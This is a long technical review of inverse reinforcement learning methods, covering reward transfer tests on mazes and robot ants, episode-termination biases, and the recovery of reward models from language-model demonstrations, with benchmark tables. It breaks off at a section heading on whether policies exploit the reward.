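The times depend on how much policy training each implementation does per iteration, so they don't show which method reaches a good reward soonest. Using demonstrations from several environments multiplies the computation, because each environment needs its own optimal policy. Villin and colleagues suggest sharing this computation by training a single policy that takes the dynamics as an input.

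### Improving the likelihood at every step

Zeng and colleagues proved, under their assumptions, that the likelihood gradient changes smoothly with θ. By a standard result, a sufficiently short step along the exact gradient then never lowers the likelihood. Chen and colleagues wanted a method whose likelihood never falls from one reward update to the next, and they argue, despite this earlier result, that gradient steps can't ensure this.

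The proposed alternative is to maximise a lower bound on the new likelihood. The bound holds the old policy fixed and subtracts a penalty Cε, where ε is the largest change in any reward. Maximising this bound can't reduce the likelihood, but it can't improve it either. Changing the rewards by at most ε raises the expert's return relative to the old policy's by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The published constant C is always larger than 2/(1 − γ), so the penalty exceeds any possible gain, and the bound is highest when the reward is unchanged. A penalty proportional to ε² would allow small changes to the reward.

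The practical algorithm, PIRO, replaces C with a coefficient that it adjusts to keep each reward change near a target size, and it takes several policy and reward steps per round. The scores below were obtained with one demonstration and are percentages of the expert's return.

| | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Humanoid | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-IRL, 2022 comparison | 77 | 86 | 86 | 98 | 84 |
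| ML-IRL, 2022 comparison | 84 | 80 | 87 | 98 | 84 |
| AIRL, 2025 comparison | 17 | 18 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| f-IRL, 2025 comparison | 17 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| ML-IRL, 2025 comparison | 91 | 97 | 91 | 101 | 87 |
| PIRO, 2025 comparison | 101 | 103 | 93 | 108 | 102 |

ML-IRL did well in both comparisons, and PIRO improved on it slightly. f-IRL's scores fell sharply in the 2025 rerun, although it used the same demonstrations as the earlier work and the original hyperparameters except for batch size and training length. This suggests that f-IRL is sensitive to such settings or that something went wrong in the rerun. AIRL's scores also call for caution, because it did about as well as GAIL in its original tests with trust region policy optimisation. PIRO scored best on each of three ant mazes and a pen-turning task, but reached only 24% to 77% of the expert's return.

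### Learning from recorded data

ML-IRL must interact with the environment to generate learner trajectories. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces the environment with a transition model learned from recorded data. The learner trains inside this model, with a penalty U(s,a) ≤ 0 where the model is uncertain, to keep it from exploiting the model's errors. The reward update is the same as in ML-IRL but uses simulated learner trajectories.

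The expert's trajectories come from the real environment and the learner's from the model, so the method maximises a surrogate for the likelihood. The error in this surrogate depends on how wrong the model is at the state-action pairs the expert visits, so Zeng and colleagues conclude that the data needn't cover other pairs. But a soft-optimal expert gives every action some probability, so the pairs it visits include every action in every state it can reach. The sample-size theorem requires enough data on all of these pairs, even though the rare ones contribute little to the error.

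When the reward is linear in known features, the surrogate is concave, because the learner's best value is a maximum over functions that are linear in θ. Every stationary point is therefore a global maximum. The paper also proves this result, but treats it as difficult on the mistaken premise that the problem is not concave.

The penalty can distort the recovered reward, because the method fits r + U to the expert instead of r alone. If the drinks machine data contain few coffees and coffee gets a penalty of −0.5, the recovered preference for tea is 0.89 instead of 1.39, with the penalty making up the other 0.5. The policy is right inside the model, but someone who reuses r without U would underestimate the preference for tea.

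In the experiments, the method performed much better when its data covered more of the expert's behaviour. On Half-Cheetah, where the expert scored 12,175, the method scored 7,641 with data from a medium-quality policy and 11,231 when the data also included expert behaviour. Behavioural cloning scored 4,472. On Hopper with the medium-quality data, however, cloning scored 2,801 and the method scored 2,453.

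Economists have long estimated preferences from recorded choices in a similar way. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* describes the offline method as essentially a neural version of the Hotz–Miller estimator, which infers the values behind people's choices from how often they make each one. The main differences are that the offline method trains a policy in a repeated loop instead of using a closed-form inversion, and that it includes the penalty for uncertainty.

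*BiCQL-ML* (2025) uses no transition model and alternates between conservative Q-learning, which keeps the values of actions missing from the data low, and reward updates that make the expert's actions more probable. Its convergence theorem states that these updates have a unique fixed point. This can't be true for a reward with a free value for every state-action pair, because potential shaping changes the reward without changing the likelihood of the expert's actions. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) applies a similar likelihood gradient to an expert and a learner who act together, and adds a penalty on the size of the reward's parameters. When several rewards are equally likely, this penalty can select the one with the smallest parameters, which may not be the expert's reward.

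## Whether recovered rewards work in changed environments

Experimenters test a learned reward in three ways, and a method can pass one test and fail the next. In the first, they score the policy trained alongside the reward. In the second, they freeze the reward and train a new policy on it from scratch in the source environment. In the third, they do the same in a target environment.

The lunch example shows how much the results can differ. In the target environment, the café and the canteen have swapped premises. The table gives the proportion of lunches at the café from day one. For a policy trained on the true reward, the proportion is 75% in both environments.

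| Reward | Learner trained alongside it | New policy, source | New policy, target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL's, at the end of training | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| AIRL's unrestricted f, attached to the turns | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| AIRL's state-only g | 75% | 75% | 75% |

All three learners imitate the worker perfectly. But when used to train a new policy, GAIL's final reward doesn't favor any action over another, and training on the unrestricted f only reproduces the turns the worker took in the original environment.

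Some published "transfer" tests measure how well a policy generalises, not whether the recovered reward works in a changed environment. *oIRL* (2020), which adds temporally extended actions to AIRL, trained agents to cross a lava field through a gap in the middle, then ran the same policies in a room with the gap on the right, without training new ones on the recovered reward. AIRL's policy averaged 0.64, against 1.00 for a policy optimised on the true reward.

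Zeng and colleagues distinguish two set-ups for an ant robot that loses the use of some legs. In "reward transfer", they recover a reward from the healthy ant and then use it to train the disabled ant. In "data transfer", they run inverse reinforcement learning on the healthy ant's demonstrations with the disabled ant as the learner. This can fit the reward to the target environment, so a good score doesn't show that the reward would work in other environments.

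### AIRL's maze and ant tests

Fu and colleagues ran the third test on two tasks. In the first, a point mass must reach a goal in a small maze by going round the left side of a wall in the source environment and round the right side in the target. In the second, a four-legged ant runs forwards, and its two front legs are shrunken and disabled in the target environment.

The new policies were trained with trust region policy optimisation. GAIL has no lasting reward to transfer, so its policy was transferred instead. The scores are means over five runs, and higher is better.

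| | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, policy moved | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

The most informative comparison is between the two AIRL rows, which differ only in whether the reward can depend on the action. The state-action reward encouraged the old path, which the wall now blocks, while the state-only reward did almost as well as the true one. The theory of disentangled rewards predicts this difference. But a state-only reward isn't sufficient by itself, since GAN-GCL also failed with one, having already done badly in the source environment.

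The healthy ant ran sideways. With the state-only reward, the disabled ant learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, but it scored only 41% of what it scored with the true reward. Fu and colleagues describe the transferred behaviour as "optimal or near-optimal", which fits the maze result much better than the ant result.

The form of the reward may also have helped. For the ant, g was a linear function of the state, which includes forward speed. Such a function can easily reward running forwards but can hardly encode a particular gait.

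### Attempts to repeat the result

Two later papers compare their own methods with AIRL on the same pair of tasks. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds a term for empowerment, an agent's influence over its own future. *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) learns a weight for each state.

| | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
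| State-only AIRL, original | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| State-only AIRL, 2018 rerun | −8.07 ± 0.50 | 175.5 ± 27.3 |
| State-only AIRL, 2022 rerun | −8.87 ± 0.79 | 111.7 ± 18.4 |
| State-action AIRL, original | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| State-action AIRL, 2018 rerun | −19.28 ± 2.03 | 46.1 ± 14.4 |

Both reruns support the original finding, and the maze score hardly changes. The ant scores vary much more. State-only AIRL scores range from 112 to 176, and the two state-action scores differ by 87 points. A gap of 10 or 20 points between ant scores from different papers is therefore weak evidence of a difference between the methods.

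In *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), new policies solved the changed maze, with high variance, but did not learn to run on the disabled ant. The paper suggests that the original ant's design, which shrank two legs and enlarged the other two, may have made relearning easier. *OPIRL* (2021) reports that its method came close to optimal in a changed maze, while the other inverse reinforcement learning methods did not.

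*f-IRL* reports that AIRL failed even without a change of environment. With one demonstration, its learner reached 19% of the expert's return on Half-Cheetah and about zero on Hopper, Walker and Ant, despite what the paper calls "tremendous tuning". A new policy trained in the source environment on the reward AIRL recovered for Half-Cheetah had a slightly negative return.

All three papers that report these failures used soft actor-critic (SAC), either to run AIRL or as the basis for their own method, whereas Fu and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation.

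### Recovering with PPO and retraining with SAC

Zhang, Liu and colleagues concluded that SAC was the cause. They recommend running AIRL with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) in the source environment, freezing the reward, and using it to train a new policy with SAC in the target environment. PPO is on-policy, so it learns only from recent steps of the current policy, while SAC is off-policy and reuses old steps.

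They tested this on five pairs of environments:

1. The original maze, with the wall moved.
2. The original maze, then a maze with several walls.
3. A two-wall maze, then the maze with several walls.
4. The healthy ant, then the ant with disabled legs.
5. The healthy ant, then an ant with legs twice as long.

For each pair, they tried all four combinations of PPO and SAC, with five seeds. For comparison, they ran OPIRL, a copied policy, a random policy, and SAC on the true reward. They published the scores as learning curves rather than numbers, so the scores can't be compared with the 130.3 above.

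Recovering the reward with PPO and then training the new policy with SAC came close to running SAC on the true reward in all five cases. When SAC recovered the reward, results were poor whichever algorithm trained the new policy. In the maze with several walls, it made little difference which maze the reward came from. The results also held at six checkpoints from the last million steps of reward training, five of them chosen at random. This matters because a reward that works at only one point in adversarial training would be of little use.

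On Swimmer, Hopper, Walker and Half-Cheetah, AIRL imitated better with SAC than with PPO. It learned faster and came close to the expert. But the rewards it learned with SAC transferred badly, so choosing between the two algorithms by imitation score would have led to the worse one for transfer.

The printed procedure leaves unclear which reward the experiments transferred. It specifies the learner's complete reward, log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π, instead of g. When training reaches the desired state, this reward is zero on every transition in the source environment. In the lunch example, with π frozen at the worker's old policy, a new policy trained on this reward would eat at the café 50% of the time in the source environment and 90% of the time after the swap. The reward would fail the second test but exceed the true reward's 75% on the third. Retraining in the source environment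 would show whether the experiments used this reward or g.

### The variance explanation

Zhang, Liu and colleagues blamed SAC's entropy bonus, but in the lunch example the bonus changed the recovered reward too little to reverse a preference. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou report the same five tests but give a different explanation, based on variance.

Their argument concerns the importance ratio ρ = π(a|s)/π_b(a|s), where π is the policy being trained and π_b is the policy that collected the data. Multiplying an update by ρ corrects for the difference between the two policies. The ratio averages 1 but varies from step to step, so they conclude that off-policy updates are noisier and that this noise spoils the recovered reward.

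However, standard SAC doesn't use this ratio. Its Q-update needs no such correction because it takes the recorded action as given and draws only the next action from the current policy. PPO uses a ratio of new to old action probabilities because it takes several gradient steps on each batch of data.

The calculation also uses a formula for the variance of a product that requires the two factors to be independent, but here both depend on the action. Suppose the drinks machine's policy chooses tea with probability 0.8, and the quantity to average is 1 for tea and 4 for coffee. Samples from the policy have a variance of 1.44. If the data instead contain tea and coffee equally often, the ratios are 1.6 for tea and 0.4 for coffee, and the weighted values are 1.6 × 1 and 0.4 × 4. Both equal 1.6, so the variance is zero, whereas the formula predicts 5.31. Off-policy data can therefore make an estimate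 less noisy.

The experiments show that the choice of algorithm in the source environment matters, but not which property of SAC causes the harm, because the entropy bonus, the reuse of old data and the style of exploration all change with the algorithm. Running SAC with no entropy bonus would help separate their effects.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues came close to this with TD3, an off-policy algorithm without an entropy bonus, and found that its returns in a maze varied widely across ten seeds. But TD3 trains a deterministic policy, which has no action density for AIRL's discriminator to use, so their result doesn't answer the question either.

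### Rewards learned without an adversary

The *f-IRL* paper repeated the disabled-ant test with its own reward and with one from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The scores were 141.1 and 145.5. It lists these beside 130.3 for AIRL and 315.5 for the true reward, which are the figures from 2017. (Its figure for GAIL, −29.9, is GAIL's maze score from the same source. The ant score was −58.8.)

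This comparison is unequal because the 2017 scores come from a different policy optimiser. The advantage over AIRL is also much smaller than the spread among the AIRL reruns, so it isn't evidence that removing the adversary improves transfer.

In the source environment, new policies trained on the two ant rewards reached 82% and 79% of the expert's return. On the disabled ant, the target environment, the same methods reached about 45% of the score obtained with the true reward. The source and target percentages have different baselines, but the drop is large.

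The paper also used a recovered reward, r_prior, in a hard exploration task where a point must find a distant goal in a room with distracting rewards. Adding λ(γr_prior(s′) − r_prior(s)) to the task's own reward, where λ is a weight, improved the results. This term is potential shaping, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged even if r_prior is completely wrong, so the improvement shows that r_prior encourages exploration but doesn't show that it is correct.

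Szot and colleagues tested BC-IRL on two continuous robotic control tasks, and in the hardest generalisation settings its success rate was more than twice that of the baselines. These tests involve states that the demonstrations don't cover, which is a different problem from a change in the transition law. A reward could be smooth and informative everywhere and still depend on what each action did in the source environment.

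Most of the 2025 and 2026 comparisons in earlier sections test only imitation or retraining in the source environment. One set of scores from January 2025 also covers a changed environment. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists scores for several methods on two ants with different disabled legs, on the pages *Inverse Reinforcement Learning on Ant Leg 1,2 disabled (Source)* and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning on Ant Leg 1,3 disabled (Target)*. The methods include AIRL-ME, a variant of AIRL, and TraIRL, which has the highest target score.

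| | Source ant | Share of expert | Target ant | Share of expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraIRL | 2,714 | 82% | 2,918 | 87% |
| AIRL-ME | 2,390 | 72% | 2,098 | 62% |
| f-IRL | 2,456 | 74% | 1,598 | 47% |
| Expert | 3,312 | 100% | 3,369 | 100% |

f-IRL is slightly ahead of the AIRL variant in the source environment but well behind in the target. This goes against any simple rule that non-adversarial rewards transfer better. The evidence is weak, though, because the listing gives neither the spread between runs nor the number of demonstrations that each method received.

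### Episodes that end early

A reward can also score well because of how episodes end. In Hopper, for example, a constant positive reward keeps the agent upright because a fall ends the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues studied this problem in 2019 and designed their discriminator-actor-critic method partly to remove what Zhang, Liu and colleagues call an "implicit bias".

The bias comes from the formula that turns the discriminator's output into a reward. Suppose the discriminator has learned nothing and outputs 1/2 everywhere. With γ = 0.99, the returns are:

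| Learner's reward | Possible signs | Episode ends after 10 steps | Episode never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | positive only | 6.6 | 69.3 |
| log D | negative only | −6.6 | −69.3 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | either | 0 | 0 |

The robot learns to stay up with the first formula and to fall as soon as possible with the second. If the episode instead ends when the agent reaches a goal, the first formula makes the agent wander without ever arriving, and the second makes it hurry to the goal. These results aren't evidence of the discriminator's quality, because the reward's sign alone determines which behavior the agent learns.

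AIRL's formula can take either sign, but reusing g can still favor longer or shorter episodes, because the recovery theorems fix g only up to a constant. The constant is harmless if it also applies after the episode ends or if all episodes have the same length. Otherwise, it can make the opposite behavior optimal. Suppose the true reward is 1 per step while a robot is upright and 0 after a fall. A recovered g of −1 while upright is the true reward plus a constant of −2. If the program still assigns 0 after a fall, instead of −2, the best policy is to fall immediately.

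One remedy is to treat the end of an episode as a separate state where the agent stays forever, and to learn a reward for that state. Another is to give all episodes the same length.

Diagnostic environments can detect such faults before they affect a benchmark. Gleave and Toyer cite seals, a suite of environments that Gleave, Freire and colleagues released in 2020 for algorithms that learn rewards or policies from people. It includes two tiny tasks in which the agent can keep moving or end the episode. Every step is worth +1 in one task and −1 in the other. A method whose reward can only be positive passes the first and fails the second, so testing on both reveals a bias that testing on Hopper alone would miss.

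Another task in the suite offers a safe path and a risky one. It detects methods that treat random outcomes as if the agent could choose them, the same error as in the path model from the first section. The suite also includes versions of the standard simulated robot tasks with fixed-length episodes.

### What a convincing test would contain

A convincing test would start with environments small enough that their transition matrices can be computed, to check whether the demonstrations determine the reward. Gleave and Toyer couldn't establish even the decomposability condition for the simulated robots, so when a reward transfers badly to the disabled ant, it is unclear whether the method failed or the demonstrations lacked the information. Adding the three-state example with the coin would be useful because success there would reveal an assumption built into the method.

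The rest of the design follows from the problems above:

- Each method gets the same demonstrations, the same form of reward and the same amount of tuning. Nobody uses the true return to select a checkpoint.
- The experimenters freeze the reward, state whether it is g, f or f − log π, and train new policies on it in both the source environment and several targets.
- One optimiser, with one training budget, trains all the new policies. It also trains policies on the true reward, on constant rewards of +1 and −1, and on the log-probabilities of a cloned policy.
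- Copying the expert's policy must fail in at least some of the targets.
- All episodes have the same length, or the reward covers what happens after they end.
- Several recovered rewards per method, with several new policies for each, show whether the variation comes from recovering the reward or from retraining.

The constant rewards matter most for interpreting the results because, with fixed-length episodes, they show what a policy achieves without any information about the task. A recovered reward can then be judged by how much of the gap between the constant reward's score and the true reward's score it closes. After the lunch swap, the policy goes to the café 50% of the time with a constant reward and 75% with the true reward. AIRL's g closes the whole gap, but with the unrestricted f the policy goes there only 25% of the time, 25 points below the constant reward.

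## Reward recovery for language models

The tests in the last section changed the environment by moving a maze's wall or disabling an ant's legs. A language model's text always grows by the same rule, so a reward learned from text needs different tests. Such a reward is useful because developers have plenty of good answers to learn from but often have no program that can score new ones. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) stresses the need to build reward models from human data.

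### Text generation as a decision process

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives the usual formulation. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. Each transition deterministically appends the chosen token to the text, until the model chooses an end token. Rewards are not discounted, and only the finished answer earns one. *Inverse-RLignment* (2024) points out that this transition law is known, so the learner can generate trajectories without a robot or a simulator. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict the tokens of good answers, is behavioural cloning in this process.

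Each state is a text whose only predecessor is the same text without its last token, so the texts that can follow a prompt form a tree. Two texts share a predecessor only if they are identical except for their last token. AIRL's decomposability condition therefore fails, because it requires chains of shared predecessors to link all states.

Behaviour doesn't change if we add a constant c to the reward of every one-token continuation of a prefix and subtract γc from the reward of the prefix itself. This is potential shaping, with a potential of −c at each of those continuations and zero elsewhere. We can do this at every prefix with a different c, so the rewards of individual tokens stay ambiguous however many demonstrations there are.

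Making the reward state-only doesn't help, because the state contains every token chosen so far. For example, the log-probability of a text's last token is a function of the text. A state-only reward can therefore encode the expert's policy, which the restriction is supposed to prevent.

So far, each finished text has been its own state. If every text instead ends in one shared state with a fixed reward, and the end token is always available, that state links all the texts beyond the prompt. The demonstrations would then determine a state-only reward. But that reward couldn't be higher for stopping after "yes" than for writing "yes" and continuing, so it couldn't be used to grade finished answers.

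Suppose an expert writes two-word drinks orders. The first word is "hot" with probability 0.8 and "iced" with probability 0.2. After "hot", tea and coffee are equally likely, and after "iced", tea has probability 0.75. The table gives two ways to assign undiscounted rewards to the first and second words.

| Order | Expert's probability | Reward for the finished order only | Each word's log-probability as its reward |
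|---|---|---|---|
| hot tea | 0.40 | 0 + 2.08 | −0.22 − 0.69 |
| hot coffee | 0.40 | 0 + 2.08 | −0.22 − 0.69 |
| iced tea | 0.15 | 0 + 1.10 | −1.61 − 0.29 |
| iced coffee | 0.05 | 0 + 0 | −1.61 − 1.39 |

The expert is soft-optimal for both rewards. The word "iced" has a reward of 0 under one and −1.61 under the other, so the demonstrations can't show whether the expert's reward penalizes the word itself or the orders that follow it. They do determine the difference in total reward between complete orders. Under both rewards, the total for a hot tea is 2.08 higher than for an iced coffee. In general, the total reward of an answer is its log-probability under the expert plus a number that depends only on the prompt.

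Demonstrations therefore determine how answers to the same prompt rank, but not how answers to different prompts compare or which token deserves the credit. The ranking is enough to train a policy, since a policy can't choose its prompts. It also allows some changes to the task, such as adding a penalty for long-winded reasoning. *rePIRL* (2026), which learns rewards for reasoning steps, gives this option as a reason to recover a reward even when one could learn a policy directly. The ambiguity does no harm here, since the shaping terms still cancel after the penalty is added. But the right size for the penalty depends on the reward's scale, which can be recovered from demonstrations only if the expert's degree of randomness is known.

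AIRL's guarantee of transfer to new transition laws has little use in text generation, where the transition law is known unless a conversation partner or software tool adds replies to the text. Transfer here means using the reward to score answers to new prompts, train a different base model, or rerank, which means picking the best of several sampled answers. A new prompt is the root of a tree that the expert never visited, so the identification theorems don't cover it, and transfer to it depends on how the reward network generalises.

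### Rewards from a model's own token scores

A reward can be computed from a trained language model without further training. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by taking exponentials and normalising. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, treat the logits as a soft Q-function and apply IQ-Learn's inverse soft Bellman operator, which gives each token the reward Q(s,a) − V(s′). They justify this by noting that next-token prediction maximises IQ-Learn's objective without its penalty.

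But that objective doesn't determine the level of the Q-values in each state, and Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, make the same point about logits. *LC-ERD* (2026) nevertheless presents the logits as mathematically equivalent to the optimal Q-function. Li and colleagues are more careful, acknowledging that even full knowledge of the expert's policy wouldn't let them approximate the true reward, and they limit their accuracy theorem to comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The rewards over a whole answer add up to its log-probability plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so the method gives a higher total reward to whichever answer is more probable under the model.

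On RM-Bench, where a reward model must pick the better of two answers, this reward was right 70.2% of the time with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The best trained reward model in the comparison scored 70.1%, and prompting the same Qwen model to act as a judge gave 64.6% at most. The recovered reward's accuracy ranged from 86.9% on easy pairs to 49.4% on hard ones, which is no better than guessing.

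Li and colleagues also trained a mathematics version of the model on its own reward. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. In their theory, the bound on the trained policy's shortfall grows linearly with answer length, while the bound for the original model grows quadratically. The policy in that theorem maximises reward with no entropy bonus, so it always writes the most probable answer. In the drinks example, it would never order anything iced, and its average reward would rise from the expert's 1.83 to 2.08. This is an improvement only if the expert's rarer orders are mistakes. If training included the entropy bonus that the expert is assumed to have, it would return the original model unchanged.

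*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), however, finds that rewards implicit in token probabilities generalise worse than those from a model with a separate reward output, especially to unfamiliar data. Another variant rewards a model's reasoning by how probable that reasoning makes the expert's answer. In tests described below, this variant did fairly well on mathematics, but on a number puzzle it barely improved on the untrained model.

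### IQ-Learn and likelihood methods

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put IQ-Learn's penalty back. For each token in the demonstrations, the loss is

−log π(a|s) + λ( log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s′) )².

The term in brackets is the token's implied reward. With λ = 0, the method is ordinary fine-tuning. It computes V from the logits, so it needs no second network. As before, the penalty determines the level of the logits only because smaller rewards reduce it.

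Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters on summarisation, translation and school mathematics. IQ-Learn gave slightly better task performance than ordinary fine-tuning and clearly more varied answers. An update of the largest T5 model took 1.36 seconds with IQ-Learn and 1.03 seconds with ordinary fine-tuning. GAIL worked on the T5 models only when it started from a fine-tuned model, and it was very hard to stabilise on PaLM2, a newer model family. Adding the learner's own samples to IQ-Learn barely improved its accuracy. The researchers attribute this to the tree structure of text generation, in which a wrong token stays in the text, so the learner can't practise returning to the expert's path as a robot can.

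There was no true reward to compare with, so the evaluation used the rank correlation between an answer's total reward and its score on the task. This was 0.64 for one summarisation measure, 0.43 for translation and 0.17 for mathematics. Rewards from an ordinarily fine-tuned model had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. The comparison is probably unfair to ordinary fine-tuning, because it pools answers to many prompts, and each total includes a term that depends only on the prompt and that ordinary fine-tuning leaves arbitrary. Correlations among answers to the same prompt would be more informative.

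Likelihood-based methods train an explicit reward model instead. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024) applies the nested formulation of ML-IRL to fine-tuning data, and *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) develops a similar formulation. The inner problem is to find the best policy for the current reward, now with a penalty of weight β for departing from a reference model π_ref, so the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β).

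The 2024 paper illustrates the benefit with a choice among three actions. Fine-tuning moves all the probability to the demonstrated actions, while the reward method leaves some on the others. The methods differ only if the reward is limited, because with unrestricted rewards they have the same optimum. For example, suppose the reference model gives the three actions equal probability, the expert always picks the first, β is 1 and rewards must lie between 0 and 1. The reward method then gives the first action a probability of 0.58, while fine-tuning gives it 1.

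### A critic that compares answers

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO, a method for models that reason before they answer. RARO starts from the same likelihood gradient. The demonstrations contain questions and expert answers but no reasoning. Computing the likelihood of an answer would require summing over every line of reasoning that could lead to it, so RARO trains against an adversary instead.

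One model acts as both the policy and the critic. As the policy, it reasons and then writes an answer. As the critic, it is shown this answer and the expert's, reasons about them, and either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. The critic receives a reward of 1 if it picks correctly, and the policy receives 1 if the critic picks wrongly. Both receive a fraction of 1 for a tie. In the settings tested on mathematics, the critic's fraction was slightly above one half, so a critic that can't tell the answers apart does better by declaring a tie than by guessing. Without the tie option, a critic facing a perfect policy could only guess, and the policy's rewards would be random.

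The table gives percentages for Countdown (making 24 from four given numbers), the DeepMath problems, and poems. For poems, the percentage is how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's. A verifier is a program that checks answers.

| | Countdown, 1.5B model | DeepMath, 7B model | Poems, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
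| Reward from the model's own token scores | 2.2 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 57.7 | 66.2 | – |

RARO beat every other method without a verifier. It came close to training with a verifier on Countdown but not on DeepMath. Each part of the design contributed to the 1.5B model's score on DeepMath, which was 41.3% with the full method, 38.6% without ties, 36.9% when the critic judged single answers, and 35.4% without the buffer of old answers that keeps the critic from forgetting past mistakes. The last score is no better than the 35.7% from fine-tuning.

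The critic can also be used to select answers after training. Cai and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question and used the critic to choose one through a knockout tournament, which raised the 1.5B model's accuracy from 41.3% to 53.6% and the 3B model's from 49.1% to 57.9%. The critic had no expert answer for comparison, so it had learned something about quality on new questions. However, it shares its weights with the policy, so these results don't show that the reward would work with another model.

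### A judge trained on reference answers

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman et al., 2026) introduces Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), which uses a separate judge that can be much larger than the policy. The judge reads one answer at a time, without the reasoning behind it, and outputs the probability D that the answer comes from the reference set. The policy's reward is D itself. If the judge becomes too accurate, its updates pause so that the policy can catch up.

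Bou and colleagues tested RAL on four-digit multiplication, a coding version of Countdown, and deriving a molecule's formula from a text description of its structure. The scores are percentages on held-out problems.

| | Multiplication | Countdown in code | Chemical formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 0.5 | 44.9 | 94.5 |
| Verifier | 93.8 | 85.8 | 67.9 |
| RAL, smaller judge (0.6B, 1.7B, 8B) | 86.1 | 71.8 | 77.3 |
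| RAL, larger judge (4B, 32B, 32B) | 94.9 | 87.8 | 81.6 |

With a large enough judge, RAL matched or beat the verifier, although it also trained for longer. Plain fine-tuning was much better than both on chemical formulas, so adversarial training isn't always the better choice.

A judge could teach multiplication better than a verifier because its scores fell as the error grew. Near misses earned more than wild guesses, whereas a verifier gives both zero. Demonstrations can't justify this partial credit, because the reference answers are never wrong. A perfect judge would also give every wrong product zero, so the helpful signal comes from the judge's mistakes, which happen to favour numbers close to the right one.

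The hardest test was to write a grant abstract for the US National Institutes of Health from its title. Evaluators saw a real abstract and a generated one and had to identify the generated one. A group of five language models chose wrongly in 35% of comparisons with RAL's abstracts, and in at most 1% with those of three leading models. Human scientists chose wrongly in 55% of comparisons with RAL's abstracts, and in 21% to 37% with those of the leading models. But their error rate was already 44% for the policy before training, and the margin of error on the 55% is 9 points, so the human results are weak evidence that training helped.

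Bou and colleagues note that one can discard the judge after training. If RAL succeeded completely, the judge would output 1/2 for every answer the policy generates, as in GAIL, so there would be little reason to keep it.

### Rewards for reasoning steps

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) presents R-AIRL, the method most closely related to AIRL. Its demonstrations include the expert's reasoning. A classifier estimates the probability D that a token came from the expert, and the reward is AIRL's log D − log(1 − D). But unlike in AIRL, the formula for D doesn't include the policy's action probabilities, so AIRL's recovery theorem doesn't apply.

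The classifier treats the learner's own reasoning as a positive example, alongside the expert's, whenever it reaches the expert's final answer. The negative examples are the learner's other attempts and copies of the expert's reasoning with errors deliberately added. When a problem has one right answer, matching the expert's answer means being correct, so these labels provide much of the information a verifier would. They also keep the reward signal from weakening as the learner improves, because wrong answers always count as negative.

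Fanconi and colleagues tested three models on mathematics, science and medical questions, scoring only the last token, every fifteenth token, or every token. The best of these versions beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine combinations of model and subject, though choosing the best of three gives R-AIRL an advantage. Scoring every token was the least reliable version. On school mathematics, the Qwen2.5 model reached 85.8% when only the last token was scored and 38.4% when every token was scored, compared with 70.1% for fine-tuning.

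They then used the rewards to pick one of 16 sampled answers. This beat a random pick in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain, from 38.4% to 55.7%, was for the model that token-by-token scoring had damaged. With last-token scoring, the same model gained 3 points on each subject. Majority voting, which needs no reward, becomes more competitive as the number of samples grows. A vote weighted by the rewards did best overall.

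The same study has the best evidence that such a reward is useful apart from the policy it was trained with. Fanconi and colleagues took rewards trained with Llama and Qwen3 models on each of the three subjects and used them to rerank answers from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model. Accuracy rose in all 18 combinations, by 1.9 to 13.0 points. In four, the reward trained on medicine gives exactly the same gain as the one trained on the subject being tested, which may be a copying error in the table. In the other 14, the rewards still transferred to another base model, and in many of those also to another subject.

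The rewards can also locate errors. When Fanconi and colleagues inserted one error into a correct solution, the sharpest drop in the token-by-token reward fell within seven tokens of the error in 55% to 81% of cases, 24 to 48 percentage points above chance. This is possible because the training data includes solutions with deliberate errors. Each is identical to a correct solution up to the error, so the classifier can only tell the two apart from that point on. Demonstrations alone would leave the rewards of individual tokens ambiguous.

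### Whether policies exploit the reward

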